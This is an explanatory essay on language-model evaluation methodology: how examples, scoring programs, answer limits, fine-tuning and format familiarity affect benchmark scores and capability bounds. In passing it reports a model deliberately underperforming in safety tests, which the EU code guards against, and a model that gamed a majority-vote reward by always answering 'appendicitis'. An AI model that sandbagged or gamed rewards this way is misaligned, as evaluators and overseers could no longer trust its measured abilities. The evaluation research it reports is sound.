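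The scoring program had an even larger effect than the examples. With the original program, Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.6 with no examples and 25.6 with five. A revised program that searched more flexibly for category names raised these scores to 90.7 and 78.5, which reduced the apparent harm from five examples from 54 points to 12. Some of the remaining loss may also come from the scoring, because the revised program accepts the first category name it finds. For example, if a model writes that an article about world markets belongs under business, the program records "world".

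Pushkin and colleagues also found that the score depended on how the answer was extracted. After one dataset example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's special marker before the answer, but 86.9% when the researchers instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a number. Its arithmetic was fine, but one example had not been enough to make it copy the marker. A reported gain or loss from examples therefore means little unless the scoring program can read replies equally well with and without examples.

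### Tasks that run against training

Examples remain valuable to recent models when the task is unlike anything common in their training. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task, built from a hidden map. Each point of a small grid held a fruit, and the model received a list of the fruits passed on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. The model had to infer from this list which fruits were neighbours. A few example pairs of fruits then showed what "two steps to the right" meant on this map, and the model had to make the same move from a new starting point.

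In this experiment, each demonstration was a complete case with its own walk and a solved question. The fruits were in different places each time, so the model could not copy the answer. Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all improved on all five grid shapes when given between one and 32 demonstrations. Each model's answer was the most probable fruit from a list of candidates, so badly phrased answers cannot explain the improvement. In all, demonstrations improved the predictions of nine models from seven families.

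To look for the map inside the Qwen3 models, the researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple program that predicts from a model's internal state which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked equally well with and without examples, so the models had inferred the map in both cases. Erasing this information hurt predictions more in the few-shot runs than in the zero-shot ones, so the examples had apparently made the models use a map they had already built. A low zero-shot score on this task therefore understates what the model inferred from the text, even when the model gets the form of the answer right.

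*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models on ordinary pictures and on altered ones that contradict what they learned in training. Sixteen examples helped more with the altered pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B still had room to improve on the ordinary pictures, so high starting scores don't fully explain the difference. It answered 86.9% of the more complex questions about ordinary pictures correctly, and the examples did not close the remaining 13-point gap. Gemma 4 was the strongest model overall and also gained the most on most tasks, so a strong model can still benefit from examples when its training favors the wrong answer.

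### How far the results apply to long documents

The results above vary too much for an evaluator who has only a zero-shot score for a long document to add a standard correction for the missing examples. No single number would suit both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, even on the same 200 news articles.

Tests with short passages are a closer comparison because they also require reading before answering. Examples raised GPT-3's score by 12.9 points on DROP and 10.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where it had to write short answers. They raised it by only 1.3 points on RACE-h, which is multiple choice, and by about 3 on CoQA and QuAC, where the questions form a conversation and the earlier answers probably served as examples. HELMET's runs at 128K tokens fit this pattern, with large gains on some tasks that have unusual or strictly scored answer formats and almost no clear gains on multiple choice.

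Based on these results, a zero-shot score is most likely to be too low for a base model that has to write its answer in an unusual form, or for any model that must choose among dozens of categories with similar names. In the second case, though, examples would have raised the score partly by teaching the model the categories. An instruction-tuned model that picks from a few lettered options probably loses little without examples. A reasoning model with a clear instruction may lose nothing, and might even have done worse with examples.

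These comparisons could miss one benefit of examples, because HELMET's placeholder examples could show only the form of the answer. In the experiment with fruits, each example included a full set of observations, and this led the models to make better use of the information in their prompts. If complete examples have the same effect with a 100,000-token document, zero-shot tests miss some ability that tests with placeholder examples also miss. Whether the effect holds for documents that long is an open question, because Matsutani and colleagues' walks were at most 80 steps long.

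## When is a zero-shot score a lower bound on capability?

A zero-shot score is a lower bound on capability if capability means the best score a model could reach using a stated set of methods that includes zero-shot prompting. This holds for the expected score, but the score an evaluator reports can be higher than that for several reasons. A valid bound can also be too low to be informative.

### The argument

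An elicitation procedure is a complete recipe for getting answers out of a model. It includes the instruction, the number of demonstrations, any fine-tuning and the room for the answer. Let s(e) be the expected score under procedure e, meaning the average the model would reach over an unlimited supply of similar questions, all marked in the same way. If E is a stated set of procedures, capability relative to E is the highest expected score in the set:

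C(E) = max s(e) over all e in E.

If E includes the zero-shot procedure z, then

s(z) ≤ C(E),

because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum.

A zero-shot score is a lower bound on capability even when examples don't help, if capability means the best expected score across the conditions tested. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment with news articles, Llama 3.3 70B did best without examples, so if we treat the results as expected scores, its capability equals its zero-shot score. Llama 3.1 8B gained over 30 points from a single example, so its zero-shot score is a loose lower bound. If capability meant the few-shot score alone, the zero-shot score would not be a lower bound for Llama 3.3 70B, because its few-shot score is lower.

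Whether E includes fine-tuning can affect how loose the bound is. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) had nine open models extract medical terms from Japanese case reports and sort them into more than a hundred categories, which separate, for instance, the patient's symptoms from other people's. They tested each model zero-shot, then again after fine-tuning it on 1,672 annotated sentences. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for five of the nine models.

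| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.337 | 0.908 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.273 | 0.914 |
| Med42-70B | 0.136 | 0.911 |
| SIP-jmed-13B | 0.025 | 0.899 |
| LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B | 0.017 | 0.833 |

The limit on answer length also differed between the two conditions, but none of Llama-3.3-70B's zero-shot answers reached it, so it does not explain that model's low score. Llama's capability is at least about 0.91 if E includes fine-tuning on these sentences, but may be far lower if E contains only prompts. Fine-tuning also taught the models the annotators' conventions, so the second column measures what someone with 1,672 annotated sentences could get from each model.

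Adding procedures to E can raise C(E) but never lower it. A lower bound for one set is therefore also a lower bound for any set that contains it. An upper bound may not hold for the larger set, because one of the added procedures might do better than everything in the original set.

### From the expected score to the reported number

Suppose a model answers 120 of 300 questions correctly, or 40%. Its expected score may be lower, because the evaluator may have happened to draw easy questions. The standard error is

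√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/300) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

A lower bound only has to account for the chance that the score is too high, so the one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors below the score, at about 35%.

This calculation treats the questions as independent. Long-document tests often ask several questions about one document, and a model that misunderstands the document may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 300 questions cover 30 documents, ten questions each, and results on any two questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the limit falls to about 32%. Han and colleagues computed their margins of error by resampling whole documents, with all their sentences, to allow for this dependence.

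Guessing matters when the claim is about the model's knowledge. If the model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives k = 0.20. The 40% is double that share, though it is still a fair estimate of the expected score, which includes lucky guesses. Using the 32% limit instead gives a k of about 0.10. A score of 40% on this test therefore supports only the claim that the model can answer about a tenth of the questions without guessing. Even this assumes random guessing, and a model that can rule out some options will guess better than that.

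Contamination inflates a score that is meant to show how well a model answers new questions. If a model answers 120 of 300 questions correctly, it scores 40%. But if 30 of the 300 were in its training data and it answered all 30 from memory, it got 90 of the other 270 right, which is 33%.

Lenient scoring has a similar effect. The scores in the table above use a relaxed rule that accepted an extracted term if its category was right and either the term or the reference contained the other, so "dermis" can match a reference that names the upper layer of the dermis. When Han and colleagues required the exact wording, MedGemma-27B's zero-shot score fell from 0.337 to 0.218 and Med42-70B's from 0.136 to 0.043. The relaxed score reasonably measures whether a model finds roughly the right passages, but it is not a lower bound on exact extraction.

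Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as Yandex did, also raises the score. A model with a 5% chance on each independent attempt has an 81% chance of solving a question within 32 attempts (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). That is a valid lower bound for someone who can check 32 answers and recognise the right one, but the expected score is 5% if the first answer has to be right.

### Choosing the best prompt

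An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the highest score also reports some luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each with an expected score of 60%, and the evaluator tries them all on 100 questions. The standard error is 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of 20 prompts lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score is expected to be

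60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

Every prompt in the set has an expected score of 60%, so C(E) is 60% and the reported 69% is 9 points too high. Subtracting the usual margin for sampling error isn't enough, because the one-sided lower limit for a score of 69% on 100 questions is still about 61%.

In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts are tested on the same 100 questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises, which does not help any one of them stand out. If the correlation between the prompts' errors is r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75 it is half as large, and the expected best score is about 65%. If every prompt got exactly the same questions right, choosing among them would add no excess. The score could still be too high because the questions happened to be easy, but the ordinary margin for sampling error covers that.

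The evaluator can avoid the selection effect by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. Brown and colleagues similarly used development questions to choose the number of demonstrations for GPT-3.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that even this overstates what a model can do from a few examples, because finding a good prompt may take many more. They gave nine models five demonstrations each and tested them on 41 kinds of facts, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. When they chose prompts using only the five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the best prompt. For most model sizes, one of their selection methods beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Part of the gap between the chosen and best prompts may be luck of the kind just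 described, since they identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the test examples.

Their objection does not affect the lower-bound argument if E contains all the prompts, because a prompt belongs to E however the evaluator found it. But it matters for claims about what someone with only five examples could achieve, since that person could use the best prompt but would have no reliable way to identify it.

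### Valid bounds that say almost nothing

A score of zero is always a valid lower bound. Two studies from 2026 reported scores near zero because they limited answer length and some models used up the limit on reasoning.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models on sorting users' requests by purpose. They limited each reply to 20 tokens, which is plenty for a label such as "alarm query". On 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible labels, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got none right. They read its output and found that it had used all 20 tokens on reasoning without giving a label. They warn against treating the result as a measure of its ability to classify.

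The same model scored 85.8% on a set of airline queries under the same limit. This was the only test whose prompt included demonstrations, and the five it included probably led the model to give a label immediately. However, 74.6% of the queries belong to a single category, so always naming that category would score 74.6%. If the model knew some answers and named that category for the rest, it would have to know the answers to about 44% of the queries to score 85.8%. That is still far from zero, although the two tests also differ in their subject and number of labels.

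If a model gets none of 500 independent questions right, its expected score under that procedure, s(z), is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The test gives no upper bound on the model's capability, C(E), because a longer answer limit might have changed the result completely.

Han and colleagues found a similar failure in a supplementary test with a limit of 3,072 tokens. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.300 with reasoning off. With reasoning on and the final answer restricted to a fixed format, it scored 0.022 and ran out of tokens before answering on 310 of the 433 sentences. The fixed format is unlikely to be the main cause, since a similar restriction barely changed the score of another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B (from 0.265 to 0.263). Both of Qwen's scores are lower bounds on its capability, so only the higher one is informative.

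Scores near zero are at least easy to notice. If a length limit cuts off only a fifth of the answers, the score may be middling and plausible, and readers have no reason to suspect a problem unless the evaluator also reports how many answers were cut off.

### What the bound leaves open

The inequality implies only that the shortfall, C(E) − s(z), is between zero and the difference between a perfect score and the zero-shot score. In Han and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised the five scores in the table by 0.57 to 0.87. SIP-jmed-13B and LLM-jp-3.1-1.8B had nearly equal zero-shot scores, but their scores differed by 0.066 after fine-tuning.

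The score is also not a lower bound on performance in ordinary use. C(E) is a maximum, and most users do not search for the best procedure or ask their questions in the form the evaluator used. Ganesh and colleagues repeated the voice-assistant test with random typing errors in the requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger relative of the model that scored zero, fell 25.9 points from 51.8%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had the highest score on clean text at 71.8%, fell 11.7 points. The researchers used only one random set of errors, so the exact losses might differ with another.

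Lower bounds on two models' capabilities also do not give a lower bound on the difference between them. If model A can score at least 50% and model B at least 40%, B may still be better, because its capability could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. To show that A is ahead, an evaluator would also need an upper bound on B's capability. In the table above, Llama-3.3-70B's lead over Med42-70B shrank from 0.137 zero-shot to 0.003 after fine-tuning.

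Changing the answer limit can even reverse a comparison. Han and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned BERT models, an older design that labels words in place and so doesn't need to write out an answer. These scored 0.836 and 0.841. With a limit of 900 tokens, all eight larger fine-tuned language models scored lower, between 0.817 and 0.830. With limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same eight scored between 0.882 and 0.914. The 900-token limit had cut off only about a fifth of the answers, but the input sentences for those answers contained about half of all the terms to be found. Evaluators can reduce some distortions in comparisons by training every model on the task before testing it (train-before-test), though an answer limit that is too short would still need fixing.

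### Claims that a model can or cannot do something dangerous

Safety evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. To show that it can, they need a lower bound on its capability. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 60% of 300 independent tasks zero-shot. The one-sided lower confidence limit is about 55%, so the model has crossed the threshold, and better prompting would not change that conclusion.

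If the model had completed 20%, the evaluator could not conclude that it was below the threshold, because showing inability requires an upper bound on C(E). Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, which they consider a fundamental limitation. They conclude that evaluations are useful but should not be the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

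A claim of ability is also limited by the task and the version of the model tested. A high score on multiple-choice questions about biology shows knowledge of biology, but linking that knowledge to building a weapon would take further evidence. Safety evaluators often test a model without its usual safeguards, which make it refuse dangerous requests. A success then shows what someone could do after stealing the model or disabling its safeguards. It does not show what an ordinary customer could get from the public service, because that customer cannot use the unprotected version.

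Reports of failure need to describe the test more fully than reports of success. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, where changing the elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than changing the model version. It can be accurate and useful to report that a model failed a set of tasks zero-shot with 20 tokens for each answer, but that result does not show that the model cannot do them.

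### Current rules on elicitation

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has detailed rules on elicitation. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the rules underlying the code from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

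The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models. For a full risk assessment, developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberately performing badly. The methods listed include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and more computation at test time. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what relevant misuse actors could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These rules specify which procedures E has to contain, and a bare zero-shot prompt will rarely be enough.

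The code also covers the practical causes of low scores. Evaluation teams must have adequate computing resources and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". This check should catch answers that ran out of tokens, such as the 310 in Han and colleagues' study. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Quicker tests during development need not meet these standards, so a zero-shot test can still serve as an early warning.

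Under one provision of the code, a developer can treat a new model as about as safe as an earlier one if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher. Poor elicitation could lower the new model's scores and make this condition too easy to meet. The code reduces this risk by applying its evaluation rules to these benchmarks and requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but it does not quantify the margin. METR's (2025) example safety framework, based partly on the code, also requires state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins.

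Developers' own frameworks are less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, including the results of capability evaluations. Its main sections do not prescribe elicitation methods, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy still leaves room for claims of inability, since an early argument that a model will not carry out sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Under an earlier version, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Both arguments need an upper bound on capability, or at least a good reason to think that the evaluation score understates capability only slightly.

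Outside reviewers have started to check for such reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% for how well it justified that its elicitation matched the efforts of potential attackers. The developer named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and stated that it aimed not to underestimate the model. The reviewers objected that the framework gave no empirical evidence that these methods were enough and did not link them to what attackers might try. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also by the Future of Life Institute, compares eight developers' practices with the code's requirements. The reported practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results based on five attempts in some tests about weapons of mass destruction.

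### When should elicitation stop?

One objection to these rules is that elicitation has no natural stopping point, because an evaluator could always try another prompt, another tool or another round of training. A definition of capability that included every possible procedure would also be useless. A developer could fine-tune a model on the test's answer key and get a nearly perfect score, which would not measure what the model could do before the fine-tuning.

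A statistical rule can limit the number of attempts with a single procedure, but it can't determine how many other procedures to try. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time. It takes 299 failures in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package for deciding when to stop sampling answers. When the estimated success rate is under 1%, the package by default multiplies its uncertainty by five, so that testing runs longer and is more likely to catch a rare success.

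The EU code ties elicitation to the misuse actors in a given risk scenario. This makes E finite in practice, since a small criminal group has limited money, skill and data. But developers must then judge the model's possible users rather than the model itself, and they can get that wrong. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them when someone invents a better elicitation method a year later. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore needs a date as well as a stated set of procedures.

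Another option is to keep increasing the effort until the score stops improving, though this can mislead. In Han and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 0.711 to 0.894 as the answer limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Doubling the limit again added only 0.017, and only two answers still reached the limit, so more tokens would probably have helped little.

In the zero-shot tests, the researchers also forced the models to answer in the correct format with valid category names. For seven of the nine models, this changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.008. An evaluator who saw only these results might have concluded that elicitation could not raise those models' scores much above 0.3. Fine-tuning then raised all seven scores above 0.8. With a safety margin large enough to cover such gains, an evaluator could almost never claim from a zero-shot score that a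 model lacks a capability.

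## How does familiarity with a test's format distort comparisons between models?

Developers train their models on different amounts of material that resembles the test, so an unfamiliar format can lower some models' zero-shot scores by a larger proportion than others' and make the ranking wrong. A model that has trained on thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions hardly needs an example of one, and it can outscore a more knowledgeable model that has trained on few.

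The simple formula of recognition × skill × compliance shows how this happens. Let s be a model's skill and f its familiarity with the format, meaning recognition times compliance. The difference between the scores of models A and B is then

f_A·s_A − f_B·s_B = f_A·(s_A − s_B) + (f_A − f_B)·s_B.

The first term reflects the difference in skill. The second comes from familiarity alone, and it disappears only if both models are equally familiar with the format. Suppose A can solve 60% of the questions and has a familiarity of 0.95, while B can solve 70% but has a familiarity of 0.75. A scores 57% and B scores 52.5%. The skill term favors B by 9.5 points, but the familiarity term favors A by 14, so the weaker model scores higher.

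### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect across 56 base models. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Unlike training on the test questions, they don't consider this cheating. Some developers, for example, include instructions and responses in the training text for base models. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by how it affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a classifier ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and the developer keeps the top 10% of the text.

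Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023. Models also differ in the amount of computation that went into their training, which they allowed for by fitting the equation

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N.

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the training computation, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The constant c marks the point where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation.

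They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, a test of school maths, they used about 600,000 maths problems. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | How models answered | Gap before | Gap after |
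|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | by letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | in writing | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | by letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | by letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | by answer text | 0.1 | not tested |
| HellaSwag | by answer text | 1.2 | not tested |

The only statistically significant gaps are those before fine-tuning in the first four rows. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, often starting from the level of guessing.

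The last two rows are especially informative because they involve no extra training. When the evaluators compared the probabilities of whole answers on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no clear advantage. With lettered options on the same questions, the newer models were more than 11 points ahead. The reverse switch, from letters to answer texts, nearly eliminated the gap on MMLU. If the newer models had simply memorised the test questions, they should have done better in both layouts. Their advantage on these tests came mostly from skill at answering by letter.

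In another check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with their untouched versions. This created gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to those between older and newer models. Fine-tuning both groups shrank the gaps to 0.6 points.

These tests were few-shot, with five demonstrations in the prompt for MMLU and GSM8K, ten for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC-Challenge, but the gaps still appeared. A few examples in the prompt are therefore not enough to make comparisons between models fair. The gaps may be even larger in zero-shot tests, although the study did not measure this.

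Fine-tuning changed a model's rank on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models, whose training text included instruction data, looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models. The Pythia models, which had probably seen little material resembling the test, scored no better than guessing at any size. After fine-tuning, all three families did about equally well for the amount of computation used to train them.

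The adjustment worked less well on two harder tests. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest questions in the MATH dataset. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four, so the models had little practice with the later letters. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Giving models the same training removes the distortion only if that training resembles the test closely enough, and some of the remaining lead could be real.

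### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, small models all score at the level of guessing, and scores rise sharply once models reach a certain size. Researchers call this emergence, and it matters for forecasting because the scores of small models don't help predict how larger ones will perform. In the equation above, the rise begins at c.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU repeatedly during fine-tuning. The second column shows the amount of training computation, in arithmetic operations, at which scores began to rise. The third shows the share of the variation in scores explained by a linear increase with the logarithm of computation.

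| Practice questions | Scores start to rise at | Explained by a steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice, a model needed about as much computation as Pythia 6.9B to beat guessing. After practice on 64,000 questions, it needed only about as much as Pythia 410M, a 23-fold reduction. The small models apparently already contained some of the answers but could not express them as letters. Many small models tend to choose option A whatever the question, so they score near 25% regardless of how much knowledge they contain. Elhelo and colleagues observed something similar within a single model, which could complete facts as sentences long before it could pick them out in negated multiple-choice questions.

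Other researchers had suggested that scores jump suddenly because accuracy is all-or-nothing, and that they would rise smoothly under a measure based on probabilities. On MMLU with lettered answers, the jump remained even under such a measure, the Brier score. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers gave a smoother rise, even when the measure was accuracy.

In an earlier abstract, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that such jumps "largely vanish" after the adjustment. The published version describes them as disappearing gradually, which fits the table better. GSM8K shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret, because hundreds of thousands of maths problems could teach a small model some maths as well as the format. An earlier rise there doesn't necessarily mean that the model already had the ability.

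### Do rankings agree after equal training?

If familiarity distorts rankings, giving every model the same training for each test should make rankings more consistent across tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, all zero-shot. In their method, called train-before-test, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of each benchmark's own training examples and chose the best version using separate validation questions.

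Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of the 1,830 model pairs differently without training and 12% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Before training, some very similar tests disagreed. The τ between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 before training to 0.84 after it. GSM8K requires a written answer and MathQA is multiple choice, so the difference in format probably hid a shared skill. NQ-Open, which consists of factual questions without answer options, had agreed least with the other benchmarks, but its average τ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

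The tests could agree on a ranking that is still wrong if fine-tuning made them all measure the same irrelevant quality, such as how easily a model adapts to this training procedure. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings with how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. For base models the two matched well, with an average τ of 0.78, which suggests that fine-tuning revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, perhaps because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

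The choice of models and benchmarks somewhat favours agreement. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sound test will rank the largest above the smallest. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. But both conditions used the same models and benchmarks, so the range of sizes alone cannot explain the rise in agreement.

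### Training on one answer and many votes

Train-before-test needs suitable training data, which many benchmarks lack. An evaluator who takes data from elsewhere can change a model's apparent ability considerably by choosing one collection over another. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. The copies' scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, differed by more than 16 points.

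Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and a program rewards the good ones, making similar responses more likely in future. It has two stages:

1. **One labelled example.** The model repeatedly answers a single question, 32 times per round, and receives a reward whenever the answer matches the key. This teaches it the task and the form of the answer.
2. **Majority votes.** The model answers the test questions themselves, again 32 times each, without an answer key. The program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it.

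Suppose that 14 of the 32 responses to a question answer 12, ten answer 15 and the rest give various other answers. The 14 responses receive the reward even if the right answer is 15. The second stage therefore helps only where the model's most common answer is usually right, so it mainly makes the model more consistent on questions it can already answer correctly some of the time.

On MATH500, the choice of labelled example changed the final score by less than 1 point. Because the second stage trains on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. In a trial with a small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as ordinary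 testing, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning.

Wang and Heckel then applied the method to a disputed question about reasoning. Several research groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better, and in published results their versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After every model had gone through the two stages, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on the outputs of a much stronger model, which Wang and Heckel suggest can produce real gains in reasoning.

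The difference can be extreme, as in a smaller experiment with a Llama 3.2 model. The table compares the base model with a version fine-tuned using the Oat-Zero method.

| Test | Version | Published score | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500 | Oat-Zero | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench | base | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench | Oat-Zero | 14.7% | 12.5% |

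A 49-point gap on MATH500 shrank to less than 6 points after the extra training. But the Oat-Zero version then scored lower than it had in the earlier paper, which suggests that the test conditions differed. Wang and Heckel took the "before" scores for the maths models from other papers, so part of the change in the gaps may come from different prompts or limits on answer length. They also did not check whether the base models had already been trained on the maths questions.

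Another possible explanation is that the base model caught up because it received much the same training as the other models, not because that training adds only familiarity. Many of the research groups had used reinforcement learning on maths problems, and so did Wang and Heckel in their second stage. The experiment shows that the base model could reach a similar level with almost no labelled data, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement should count as reasoning.

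### A medical test with no room for an average example

MIMIC-CDM is a clinical benchmark with long test material. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built it from the hospital records of 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain. Each had one of four conditions: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). In the version that provides all the information at once, the model reads the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports, then names the diagnosis.

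All the models that Hager and colleagues tested had a window of 4,096 tokens, and an average case took up 2,080. Two average cases need 4,160 tokens, so a complete worked case would not fit beside an average test case, even before counting the instruction and the answer. Two unusually short cases could fit, but the longest case, at 15,023 tokens, would not fit even on its own. When a case did not fit, the models had to summarise the scan reports. The window would have ruled out worked examples for much of the test, although Hager and colleagues do not cite it as a reason for leaving them out.

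Three general-purpose chat models based on Llama 2 scored between 58.8% and 67.8% on this version. On a sample of 80 patients, doctors scored 16 to 25 points higher than the models. Small changes in wording affected the models differently. When the instruction asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis rose by 7.0 points, while WizardLM's on cholecystitis fell by 10.6. Another model, Meditron, diagnosed most cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" and did not mention inflammation. It may have missed the inflammation, or it may not have inferred how specific the answer had to be. A worked case could have helped distinguish these explanations.

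Wang and Heckel tested newer models on the same version, with prompts of at most 4,000 tokens. In the first stage, they used four labelled cases, one for each condition, to update the model's weights, so the cases took up no room in the prompt. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a model specialised in medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86.0%. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up close to the doctors' accuracy.

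At least one model needed the labelled cases. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Unanimous answers always win the majority vote, so the model was rewarded without diagnosing the cases, and its accuracy was 25.0%.

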